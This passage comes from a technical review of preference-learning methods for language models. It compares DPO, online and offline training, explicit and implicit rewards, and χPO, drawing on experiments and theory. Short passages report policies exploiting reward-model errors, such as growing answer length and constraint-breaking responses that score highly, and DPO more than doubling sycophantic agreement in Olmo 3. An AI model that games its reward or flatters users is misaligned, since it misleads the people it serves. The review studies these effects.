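It is not settled why the implicit reward does better in code and, after training on UltraFeedback, in mathematics. Lin and colleagues found the opposite with Gemma-2B, also trained on UltraFeedback: the explicit reward scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7% on RewardBench's reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code. They used far more comparisons and fewer training passes, which may contribute to the difference. The evidence for the explicit reward's advantage is therefore stronger for unfamiliar wording and ordinary chat than for a new subject.

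### Is DPO's task harder?

Another explanation some researchers had proposed is that a DPO policy's implicit reward might be less accurate because the policy has to produce answers as well as check them, and producing an answer is often harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues reject this explanation because the implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. They prove that a policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 2 and β = 1, the factor is 7.4, so a model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer can learn to recognise correct answers and still almost never write one.

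They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points, the implicit reward identified valid routes in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. However, the policy that defines the implicit reward wrote no valid routes itself.

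Two smaller differences did not explain the gap either. On UltraFeedback, the pattern remained when the explicit reward used the average vector over the whole response and when the implicit reward left out the reference model.

### Labels for the policy's own responses

In iterative DPO, developers can label the policy's new responses with either the implicit or the explicit reward, so they can test how a difference in accuracy between the two affects what the policy writes.

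Lin and colleagues trained both rewards on UltraFeedback, starting from Gemma-2B. The DPO policy then wrote eight responses to each new prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a training pair. The length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 5.88% for the original model and 10.09% after ordinary DPO. Two rounds of training on the new pairs raised it to 13.86% when the explicit reward model scored the responses, and to 11.13% when DPO's implicit reward did.

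Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found a similar difference with a gold reward. They relabelled HH-RLHF using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, then trained an explicit and an implicit reward from the same Pythia model. The explicit reward was better at picking out the best and worst responses at every sample size tested, from 2 to 16 responses per prompt. After three rounds of iterative DPO with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, the average win rate was 72.7% with explicit labels and 66.8% with implicit ones, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO.

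The training settings may have contributed to this gap. Zhang and colleagues say they used the same settings throughout, but they also list a learning rate ten times higher for the explicit reward model than for DPO. At the lower rate, a single pass over about 4,700 training prompts may not have trained the DPO policy enough. Lin and colleagues tuned each method separately, so this problem affects their result less.

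Implicit labels can still be useful. In both experiments, training on them improved on ordinary DPO, and *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) proposes a form of iterative DPO that uses no other source of labels. The method adjusts the implicit reward for length before choosing the training pairs, a step the paper describes as critical.

### Using the explicit reward without new responses

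Zhang and colleagues also used the explicit reward to improve offline training, in a method called DP3O. A reward model first estimates the probability p that an annotator would choose the response labelled as preferred. DPO's target for this probability is always 1. DP3O replaces it with

t = α + (1 − α) · p,

where α is between 0 and 1, and minimises

−t · log σ(m) − (1 − t) · log σ(−m),

where m is the gap in implicit reward between the two responses.

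If p is 0.7 and α is 0.5, the target is 0.85 and the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.85/0.15), about 1.73. If the reward model disagrees with the label and p is 0.2, the target is 0.6 and the best gap is about 0.41. The best gap is finite, as in IPO, but its size depends on how clear the preference seems. Fisch and colleagues' reward model distillation uses the same idea but matches differences in reward rather than probabilities.

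The table gives average win rates, scored by the gold reward, against the fine-tuned model's responses and the dataset's preferred responses. In two further runs, Zhang and colleagues made the labels noisier by reversing each preference with a probability of 30% or 45%.

| Method | No added noise | 30% reversed | 45% reversed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.9 hours |
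| Reward model distillation | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% | 1.5 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.6 hours |
| Iterative DPO, explicit labels | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.7 hours |

DP3O gained 4.7 points over DPO without new responses or human labels. The reward model cannot add information that the comparisons lack, so it must have helped the policy learn more from them. An explicit reward model also worked better as a teacher than an implicit one.

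The last row shows a danger of relying on a separate reward model. With 45% of preferences reversed, the reward model learnt little, and iterative DPO trained for three rounds on firm labels derived from that model's unreliable scores. The resulting policy was far worse than one trained offline directly on the noisy labels.

The gains were smaller with larger models. After training on UltraFeedback, DP3O's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6% for Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and 19.3% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.2%. DP3O also did less damage to mathematics, a skill outside ordinary chat. It lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 46.3% to 43.3%, while DPO lowered it to 38.7%.

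### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Zhang and colleagues also tested directly for overfitting in the strict sense. They replaced HH-RLHF's training labels with coin flips and trained both rewards for three passes, starting from the same 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. DPO's training loss fell almost to zero, while its loss on correctly labelled validation data rose substantially. The explicit reward model's loss stayed close to that of guessing on both the training and validation sets. This held at every β they tried.

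They attribute the difference to the last layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in the explicit model and 103 million in the policy. They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error in the predicted preferences (measured by squared Hellinger distance) is at most

2 · log(N/δ) / n,

where n is the number of comparisons and N is the number of preference functions that the model can choose from. The proof assumes that one of these functions is correct. A policy can probably represent more functions than an explicit reward model, which makes this limit looser, but a looser limit does not prove that the actual error is larger.

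The experiment is strong evidence that DPO can memorise noise more readily than an explicit reward model under the same training settings, but it does not show that explicit reward models avoid memorisation altogether. Razin and colleagues' explicit reward models fitted nearly all of their 2,000 comparisons after five passes, and Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorisation in a reward model of only 1 billion parameters. More passes or a higher learning rate might have caused the explicit reward model in this experiment to memorise noise too.

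### From ranking pairs to writing text

Accuracy on pairs is an imperfect measure of the quality of generated text, as the Pythia runs showed. Suppose a policy writes response A 98% of the time and responses B and C 1% of the time each. If its implicit reward puts B and C in the wrong order, its accuracy on the three possible pairs falls from 100% to 67%, but users would hardly notice. A lower DPO loss can also accompany worse text. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs two models with DPO losses of 0.51 and 0.78. The model with the lower loss wins 54% of comparisons with the original model, while the other wins 67%.

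This objection makes Lin and colleagues' accuracy tables weaker evidence about the quality of DPO's responses. It applies less to the iterative DPO experiments, which evaluated the policies' own text and changed only the source of the labels. In those experiments, the more accurate reward produced the better policy in both studies.

But iterative DPO uses a reward only to choose among a few samples in each of two or three rounds, whereas PPO optimises against it throughout training. Lin and colleagues suggest that their findings favour reinforcement learning over DPO, but they did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. An explicit reward that ranks new responses 3 points more accurately could still lead to a worse policy if PPO shifts the policy towards responses that the reward overrates.

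## The same labels used offline and online

A more accurate reward does not guarantee a better policy, so researchers also need to compare the trained policies' responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compares two ways of training policies from the same labels, both using the IPO loss. The offline policies learned from the responses in a preference dataset. The online policies learned from pairs of responses they had just written, and a preference model trained on the same dataset chose the winner of each pair.

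### Why an online advantage is surprising

In online preference training, a preference model scores the new responses. That model was trained on the same comparisons that the offline policy uses directly, so the scores add no new human labels. By contrast, a program that learns chess by playing gains new information from every game, because the rules determine who won.

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that a preference model and its outputs can contain no more information about annotators' preferences than the original labels do, and they may contain less. Offline training on those labels may still do worse than online training with the preference model, because the inequality limits only what a method could learn from the labels, and a particular method may learn much less.

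### The comparison

The design follows Gao and colleagues' experiment. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model was trained on human comparisons and then relabelled them. The policies and the ordinary preference models had 770 million parameters in most runs, and all were built with T5X, Google's implementation of the T5 language model. A preference model takes two responses together as input and estimates the probability that the first is better, so its estimates do not have to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

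Tang and colleagues used four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and Chatbot Arena. They used the gold model to compare each policy's responses with those of a strong fixed policy, which had been trained online on the gold model's comparisons. They tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline policies but only one setting for the online policies, so the tuning favoured offline training.

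Both the offline and online policies overoptimised as their KL divergence from the starting policy grew. At the same divergence, the online policies generally performed better. Their peak performance was also higher on all four datasets, by a clear margin on summaries and helpfulness and a smaller one on the other two. The test prompts came from the training data, so the experiment does not show how either policy type handles new prompts.

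### Coverage, quality, loss and size

Online training might do better than offline training because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the preference model's labels. Offline training on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because every update is the same. They then trained offline on the same pairs in shuffled order. The resulting policies did little better than ordinary offline ones, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came much closer to the online result. With the IPO loss, neither coverage alone nor the preference model's labels explain the gap, since the shuffled pairs had both. Performance dropped only when the pairs were heavily shuffled.

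Shuffling also moved some weak responses from early in the online run to the end of training, which might have hurt the result. To test whether better responses would help, the researchers had the finished online policy write both responses in every pair and the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the fine-tuned model and performed far worse than the policy that had written the data. In theory, offline IPO should improve on that policy, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. But the theory assumes that the policy that wrote the data could write any response, whereas a real policy concentrates on a small fraction of them.

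The IPO loss might cause the gap, because it depends only on the difference between two responses. Tang and colleagues replaced it with one that only trains the model to imitate the winner of each pair. Online training still did better except on Chatbot Arena, so the IPO loss cannot be the whole cause. But with the new loss, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage explains more of the gap than it does with IPO.

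Larger policies did not remove the gap either. Policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters reached higher peak performance. As the policy grew, training on shuffled online data came much closer to online training on two of three tasks, while ordinary offline training narrowed the gap more slowly. The researchers had to use smaller batches and fewer steps for the larger models, so the trend with size is less certain than the main result.

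### Better at ranking, worse at writing

The remaining explanation was that preference models ranked responses more accurately than offline policies did. Preference models ranked 70–90% of their training pairs correctly, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. The preference models were also usually more accurate on the online policy's new responses, although their accuracy fell as that policy moved away from the original data. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that explicit rewards are more accurate on unfamiliar data.

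But ranking pairs better did not make a policy write better responses. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the original pairs correctly and online policies slightly under half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies alone, ranking accuracy was almost unrelated to win rate.

For example, suppose there are four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The dataset compares only A and B, and annotators prefer A. The best response, D, is not in the dataset.

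| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Offline policy | 4% | 1% | 60% | 35% |
| Online policy | 2% | 3% | 10% | 85% |

The offline policy ranks A above B, matching the label, but produces the best response less often than before. The online policy gets the only labelled pair wrong and produces D 85% of the time.

In online training, the pairs keep changing because the policy writes different responses after learning from each batch. The policy therefore does not learn to rank a fixed set of pairs. As it trains, it becomes more likely to write responses that the preference model favours. In Tang and colleagues' runs, both online and offline policies became less likely to write the dataset's preferred responses, and the fall was steeper offline.

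Even the online policies ranked pairs of their own responses no better than chance. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the theoretically best policy would rank every such pair correctly, so all these policies were probably far from optimal.

The Pythia runs also showed this mismatch between how well a model ranks responses and how well it writes them. The mismatch is a weaker objection to measuring a separate reward model's accuracy, because that model only has to judge responses.

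### Responses close to the starting policy

Tang and colleagues then looked for data that would help offline training. They combined responses from the fine-tuned starting policy and from the online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps, and had the gold model label every pair.

Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. Pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000 did not help, even though they differed clearly in quality. The original dataset was hard to beat, probably because the starting policy had been fine-tuned on its responses and already wrote similar ones. Training on such responses resembles the start of an online run, when the policy learns from its own early outputs.

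Later results with a larger model support this. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often it updated the model that generates the training responses. In the offline runs, the original model generated all the responses. An outside reward model ranked chat responses, and a program checked answers to math problems.

| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length |
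|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

The offline and online DPO runs used the same judge for each task, so the judge cannot explain the gap between them, which must come mainly from how recent the responses were. In the mathematics runs, updating the response generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, but in the chat runs the same interval made training unstable. The chat policies trained online also wrote longer and longer answers, because the reward model gave them higher scores. AlpacaEval's correction should remove much of the advantage from length, but perhaps not all.

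The reward model in this experiment learned from other data, so the results do not show how much a policy can gain from one fixed set of human labels.

### A simpler thing to learn first

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested that question more directly and proposed a reason for the gap. Like Rafailov and colleagues, they proved that offline and online training lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. Their conditions include a reward model that can express exactly the same rewards as the policy.

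In practice, the results differed. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then trained a DPO policy and a reward model on the same 93,000 comparisons. For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new training pair. The DPO loss and settings stayed the same. GPT-4o preferred the online policies' summaries, and the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points when they trained on smaller fractions of the dataset.

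A round of online training also improved a finished offline DPO policy without any new human labels. These runs were only loosely online, because the policy generated all its summaries before each round of training. The runs' success suggests that a policy can benefit from its own responses without constantly generating new ones, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding about data close to the starting policy.

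Swamy and colleagues do not think that a policy's own responses are valuable in themselves, since the reward model's labels add no information about human preferences. They tested several other explanations:

- Extra training pairs might make the best policy easier to find. Adding prompts from the fine-tuning data nearly tripled the online training set, but win rates hardly changed.
- Reward models might benefit more than policies from varied data. When all the comparisons came from the fine-tuned policy and GPT-4o labelled them, online training still improved the offline DPO policy.
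- Online training might be better at keeping the policy near the reference model. The gap remained although both kinds of run used the same penalty. Some theorems do give online methods an advantage when coverage is poor, and Swamy and colleagues accept that this may contribute.

They also found that explicit reward models fitted held-out comparisons better than implicit rewards did, even on data from the same source as the training data. Leaving the reference model out of the implicit reward narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

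Their explanation is that judging a response can be simpler than writing one. For example, a learner might know the layout of a 100-cell maze but not which cell is the goal. There are 100 possible goals, and each determines the best direction from every cell. A learner that ignores this structure must choose one of four directions separately in each cell, which gives 4^100 possible policies. The number of examples needed typically grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That logarithm is about 4.6 for the goals and 139 for the policies.

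Learning a reward first therefore narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, RLHF then finds the policy in this smaller set that best fits the comparisons. DPO cannot narrow the search this way, because learning its implicit reward means learning the probability of every next token.

Unlike the learner in the maze, a neural reward model can be as large as the policy and can represent very complicated functions. The explanation therefore works only if training also favours simple rewards when they fit the data. There is evidence that training neural networks does this, but researchers disagree about why.

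### Testing the explanation

If summaries are easier to judge than to write, a small reward model should be enough. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as models of the policy's size, and larger ones brought no clear gain. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models raised the peak in quality, but they optimised the policy much harder, which gives it more chances to exploit a small model's errors.

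The explanation also predicts that the online advantage will disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which require very little planning. A round of online training raised the offline policy's win rate by at most about one point.

Another test replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human reference summary. To judge summaries by this score, a model must know the reference, and a policy that knows the reference can copy it. Online training did not improve the ROUGE-L score, but a second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly.

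Both results match the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was not given the reference summaries, so its scores may have been inaccurate. Under the proposed explanation, the gap should also vanish with enough data, but it stayed roughly constant over the range tested. Swamy and colleagues suggest that summarisation needs far more comparisons than their dataset contained.

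Razin and colleagues raised a stronger challenge. Their work on Hamiltonian cycles is evidence against the idea that the difficulty of writing answers makes the implicit reward less accurate. They accept that this difficulty may still explain why DPO policies write worse responses than RLHF policies, but they suggest DPO's reliance on particular words as another possible cause. The two-word test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because such short summaries also leave little room for paraphrase.

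Explicit reward models may have a further advantage in reinforcement learning, because the rewards they give to different responses are further apart, which provides a stronger training signal. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the average gap between the rewards for the two responses was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones.

Judging is not always easier than writing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were better at checking facts than producing them only at certain levels of exposure to those facts in training. It also cites earlier work in which models seemed better at generating than verifying. Swamy and colleagues' explanation may therefore apply to summaries and long reasoning tasks but not to every kind of prompt.

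### Current training recipes

Developers have not settled on offline or online methods alone. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and published recipes differ mainly in how they combine the last two.

Several developers now use online DPO with a reward model. *Ministral 3* (2026) uses it as the final stage for reasoning models, after reinforcement learning, and the reward model scores only the answer, not the reasoning before it. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) cites the mismatch between offline data and the policy's own responses as its reason for training online. Its reward model estimates the probability that each response in a pair is the better one, so a 55% to 45% split teaches the policy only a weak preference. This should limit the damage from uncertain labels.

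Online and offline pairs can also be combined. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used both kinds for a 70-billion-parameter model and online pairs for an 8-billion-parameter one.

Other developers keep DPO offline but train the model on its own responses. For AMALIA, a Portuguese language model, the best results came from sampling 32 responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model and pairing those that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Tang and colleagues' data experiment supports a similar approach. However, *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes declines in performance. The developers suspect these arose because the reward model gave higher scores to responses that broke the prompt's constraints. They added other preference datasets to strengthen mathematics and instruction following.

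Offline DPO can also be useful when other models write the responses, as it was for Olmo 3, an open model family. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes delta learning, which pairs a response from a capable model with one from a much weaker model. The developers used it to improve reasoning, not to match human taste, and argue that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. Tang and colleagues found that contrast alone did not help, but they used much smaller models and a different source of responses.

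The method can increase sycophancy as a side effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training on only the delta-learning pairs raised the rate more than training on only the GPT-judged pairs.

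Offline DPO can also fail for reasons unrelated to preferences. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reused Olmo's preference pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it had been after fine-tuning. DPO helped once the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance work between the subnetworks. The same recipe had not caused this problem in an ordinary model.

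Developers also still use reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-Cascade. When a program can check the answer, they often skip the learned model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in Mellum2's reinforcement learning data has an automatic correctness test, which avoids a reward model whose noise might dominate training.

Many chat prompts have no such test, so developers may need both kinds of reward. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and math prompts together raised it to 57.3% and still improved chat performance.

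## What theory says about when a separate reward model helps

Experiments that compare PPO with DPO usually change several things at once. Theorists can isolate the effect of each change, but only under assumptions that may not hold for language models. In some of their analyses, DPO does worse because the data covers some responses poorly, and in others because of limits on what a policy network can represent.

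### Coverage and the KL penalty

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), assuming that the reference model wrote the compared responses. A large ratio means that the policy often writes a response that the dataset would rarely contain.

Global coverage requires a single limit C on this ratio for every possible policy and response. One possible policy always writes the reference model's least likely response, so the reference model must give that response a probability of at least 1/C. This is a very demanding condition for language models. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and C must be at least about 10³⁰. Local coverage limits the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

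Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives C zero probability. Suppose also that DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are each only 0.01 below those of the best policy. At β = 0.1, the probabilities of A and B are then e^(−0.1), or 0.905, times their values under the best policy, and the other 9.5% can go to C. If any of it does, the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite and the KL-penalised objective is minus infinity. A similar example from Xu and colleagues relied on completely certain preferences, whereas this one needs only a tiny error in the implicit rewards.

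The infinite penalty still requires a probability of exactly zero, which language models never assign. If the reference model wrote C once in a million responses, C would add only about 0.11 to the penalty. So the theorem shows that DPO lacks a guarantee, but it doesn't show that DPO will collapse.

RLHF avoids the problem if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. The reference model earns at least −R and pays no penalty, and the best policy must do at least as well. That policy's average reward is at most R, so its KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall from the best possible value of the objective is then at most

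- (global coverage limit) · √(error of the implicit reward) for DPO, and
- (local coverage limit) · √(error of the reward model) for RLHF,

where both errors are mean squared errors on the reference model's own responses. The local limit is never larger than the global one.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same example if the reward model could give C an unlimited score. They argue that this is unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, while nothing comparable limits DPO's implicit reward. They also show that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if one first discarded every policy with a KL divergence above 2R/β. The advantage therefore comes from controlling the divergence, which does not require a separate reward model.

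The hybrid method HyPO controls the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy without a reward model. At each step, it calculates the DPO loss on labelled pairs. It then samples responses from the current policy to prompts in the dataset. It uses these responses, which need no labels, to estimate the KL divergence and adds a multiple of the estimate to the loss.

With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. On chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MT-Bench score fell from 8.10 to 8.09 with HyPO and to 7.75 with DPO. HyPO's win rate on summaries was still below published results for PPO, so coverage may not explain the whole gap. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may also generalise better, which would fit Lin and colleagues' accuracy tests.

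Poor coverage does not always cause harm, because a model can extrapolate from the responses it has seen. Suppose a single feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 for responses A, B and C, and each response's true reward equals its feature. The reference model gives all three the same probability, but the dataset compares only A and B. With β = 1 and unlimited comparisons, a policy that scores responses by this feature learns to give them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. A and B both become less likely, and C, the best response, becomes twice as likely even though no annotator saw it. But the same data would produce the same policy if C were a bad response. A policy makes this mistake when it learns from a preference for slightly longer answers to write very long ones.

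### A stronger penalty in place of a reward model

No offline method can avoid overoptimisation if the comparisons lack the information needed to judge new responses, but a better method might avoid it if existing ones misuse the information they have. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that existing methods do misuse it. No method can identify a good response that the data does not cover, but a method can avoid assuming that such a response is good. Theorists call this pessimism: judging each policy by the worst reward that is consistent with the data.

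Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Write z for a response's ratio π/π_ref. The χPO loss is

−log σ(β·φ(z_w) − β·φ(z_l)), where φ(z) = z + log z,

and the method clips the difference inside σ to a fixed range. DPO uses log z alone. In DPO, doubling a response's probability always adds 0.69β to its implicit reward. In χPO, it adds 1.69β if the response is as likely as under the reference model, and 100.69β if it is already 100 times as likely. A given reward therefore supports a much smaller rise in probability.

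The new term comes from adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. For the policy that maximises such an objective, each response's reward equals β times the derivative of the penalty function at z, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Up to constants, the derivative is log z for KL and z for chi-squared. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce some responses' probabilities to exactly zero, and the relation doesn't hold for those responses.

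KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities over the policy's responses, while chi-squared divergence depends on the average of the ratio. If the policy writes a response 10% of the time that the reference model writes once in a million times, the ratio is 100,000. That response adds about 1.2 to the average logarithm and 10,000 to the average ratio. The average ratio also determines how far a reward model's errors can mislead a policy, as in the bound from Tang, Chen and He, so the chi-squared penalty is largest where the reward is least reliable.

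Suppose the reference model writes a particular response once in 10,000 times, and the learned reward model wrongly gives it a reward of 1 and every other response 0. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty lets the response's probability rise to 69%, while χPO's penalty lets it rise to only 0.09%. χPO's penalty would limit a rare response just as much if it really were better.

Huang and colleagues use an example with four responses, A, B, C and D, to show why adjusting β cannot fully repair DPO. The reference model gives A a probability of ½, B and C a probability of 1/(2n) each, and D the rest, where n is the number of comparisons. A has a reward of 0.5 and D has a reward of 0. Either B or C has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, but the learner does not know which.

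With n = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither B nor C appears in the data. Suppose this happens and the learner guesses that C is the good one when it is really B. The table gives the resulting policies at β = 0.05.

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| χPO | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

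DPO does much better at β = 0.15, writing A 94% of the time, but a developer would have to find that value. In a version with two prompts, Huang and colleagues prove that for any β, DPO's shortfall can shrink no faster than 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves 1/log n and divides 1/√n by about 32.

In the four-response example, RLHF with a KL penalty would choose the same policy as DPO if it fitted the same wrong reward, so a separate reward model does not help there. Huang and colleagues also analyse RLHF with a chi-squared penalty, which has a guarantee similar to χPO's.

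For χPO, the guarantee covers every policy π* that one might compare it with. With a suitable β and with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO's average reward falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C* · log(N/δ) / n).

Here C* is the average of π*/π_ref over responses sampled from π*, R is the largest possible reward, V bounds the differences in implicit reward, and N is the number of policies the model can represent. The policy that always outputs A has C* = 2, so χPO should perform comparably to it even though B and C are poorly covered. For DPO, the corresponding term depends on the worst-covered policy the model can represent.

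The result requires that the compared responses come from the reference model, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the policy can represent the best policy under the new penalty. The best β depends on C*, which developers don't know, and choosing β without it gives a weaker bound. If rewards range from 0 to 5, the factor e^(2R) is about 22,000, so developers can't use the formula to decide how many comparisons to collect.

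Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries, measuring win rates at the end of training.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerated a weak penalty and repeated data far better than DPO. This is the strongest case that a purely offline method can resist overoptimisation. But at their best settings the two methods were within a percentage point of each other, and χPO also declined at β = 0.05. Its advantage is mainly that it is harder to misconfigure. Nguyen and colleagues' later comparison of χPO with DPO had mixed results.

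Several researchers have proposed adding an imitation loss to DPO, an apparently simpler way to be pessimistic. Huang and colleagues prove that this method fails in the two-prompt example. Its existing guarantees require the set of possible rewards to be convex, meaning that the average of any two rewards in the set is also in the set. Neural networks do not generally satisfy this requirement.

### What the reward model and the policy can represent

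Coverage matters less if the policy cannot express the right answer. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited. It assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and measures each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the best policy? | Result |
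|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF, sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both have the same limits; otherwise either can win |

One example illustrates both middle rows. Suppose responses A and B have a true reward of 1, C has a true reward of 0, and the reference model gives all three the same probability. Suppose also that a network must score C as the average of its scores for A and B.

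If the policy has this limit, DPO cannot satisfy both kinds of comparison. Preferring A to C requires A's score to be above B's, and preferring B to C requires the opposite. With equal numbers of each comparison, their effects cancel and DPO leaves the policy unchanged, with a value of 0.67. An unrestricted reward model learns all three rewards correctly. At β = 0.1, RLHF then trains the policy to avoid C by always writing A, or always writing B, for a value of 0.89.

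If the reward model is restricted instead, it gives all three responses the same score, and RLHF leaves the policy unchanged, with a value of 0.67. An unrestricted DPO policy learns to divide its probability between A and B and reaches a value of 0.96.

When the reward model and the policy have the same limits, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO because it trains on responses the current policy generates. Online DPO does not always help when only the policy is limited. Shi and colleagues checked numerically that it can then converge to the same inferior policy as offline DPO.

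### Why a simple reward can require a complicated policy

Shi and colleagues argue that the second row of the table is more typical of language models than the third, because a policy has more to learn than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores only finished responses, while a policy chooses one token at a time and so must also account for what will probably follow.

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first earns nothing, and the second earns 2 if it is good and 0 otherwise. The reference model writes a good second token 90% of the time after "a" and 10% of the time after "b". At β = 1, the best policy increases the odds of "a" over "b" by a factor of

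(0.9e² + 0.1) / (0.1e² + 0.9) ≈ 4.1,

although neither token has any reward of its own. The policy has to learn such an adjustment for every possible first token.

This can destroy sparsity, the property that a reward depends on only a few features. Suppose each first token has d features and only k of them affect the reward. A reward model can search for a solution with few non-zero weights, but the best policy may need all d. In one constructed two-token task with n comparisons, Shi and colleagues prove that the error in the learned reward is

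- at most about √(k · log d / n) for a reward model trained to favour few non-zero weights, and
- at least about d/n for DPO.

With k = 5, d = 10,000 and n = 100,000, the two bounds are 0.02 and 0.10, ignoring constants. The second falls faster as n grows and drops below the first at about 2 million comparisons, after which the bounds do not show which method is better. Ordinary reward models also are not trained in the special way that the first bound requires. The result gives a precise case of Swamy and colleagues' idea that judging can be simpler than writing, but it does not establish how often the case occurs.

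Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on safety data. With a perfect reward model and half of the policy's layers frozen, RLHF did better than online DPO. With a weakened reward model and a fully trainable policy, online DPO did better. In another test, explicit reward models' lead in accuracy over DPO's implicit reward grew as the dataset shrank from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000. The first two results concern online DPO, so they don't directly test offline DPO.

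### An answer that depends on which pairs annotators compared

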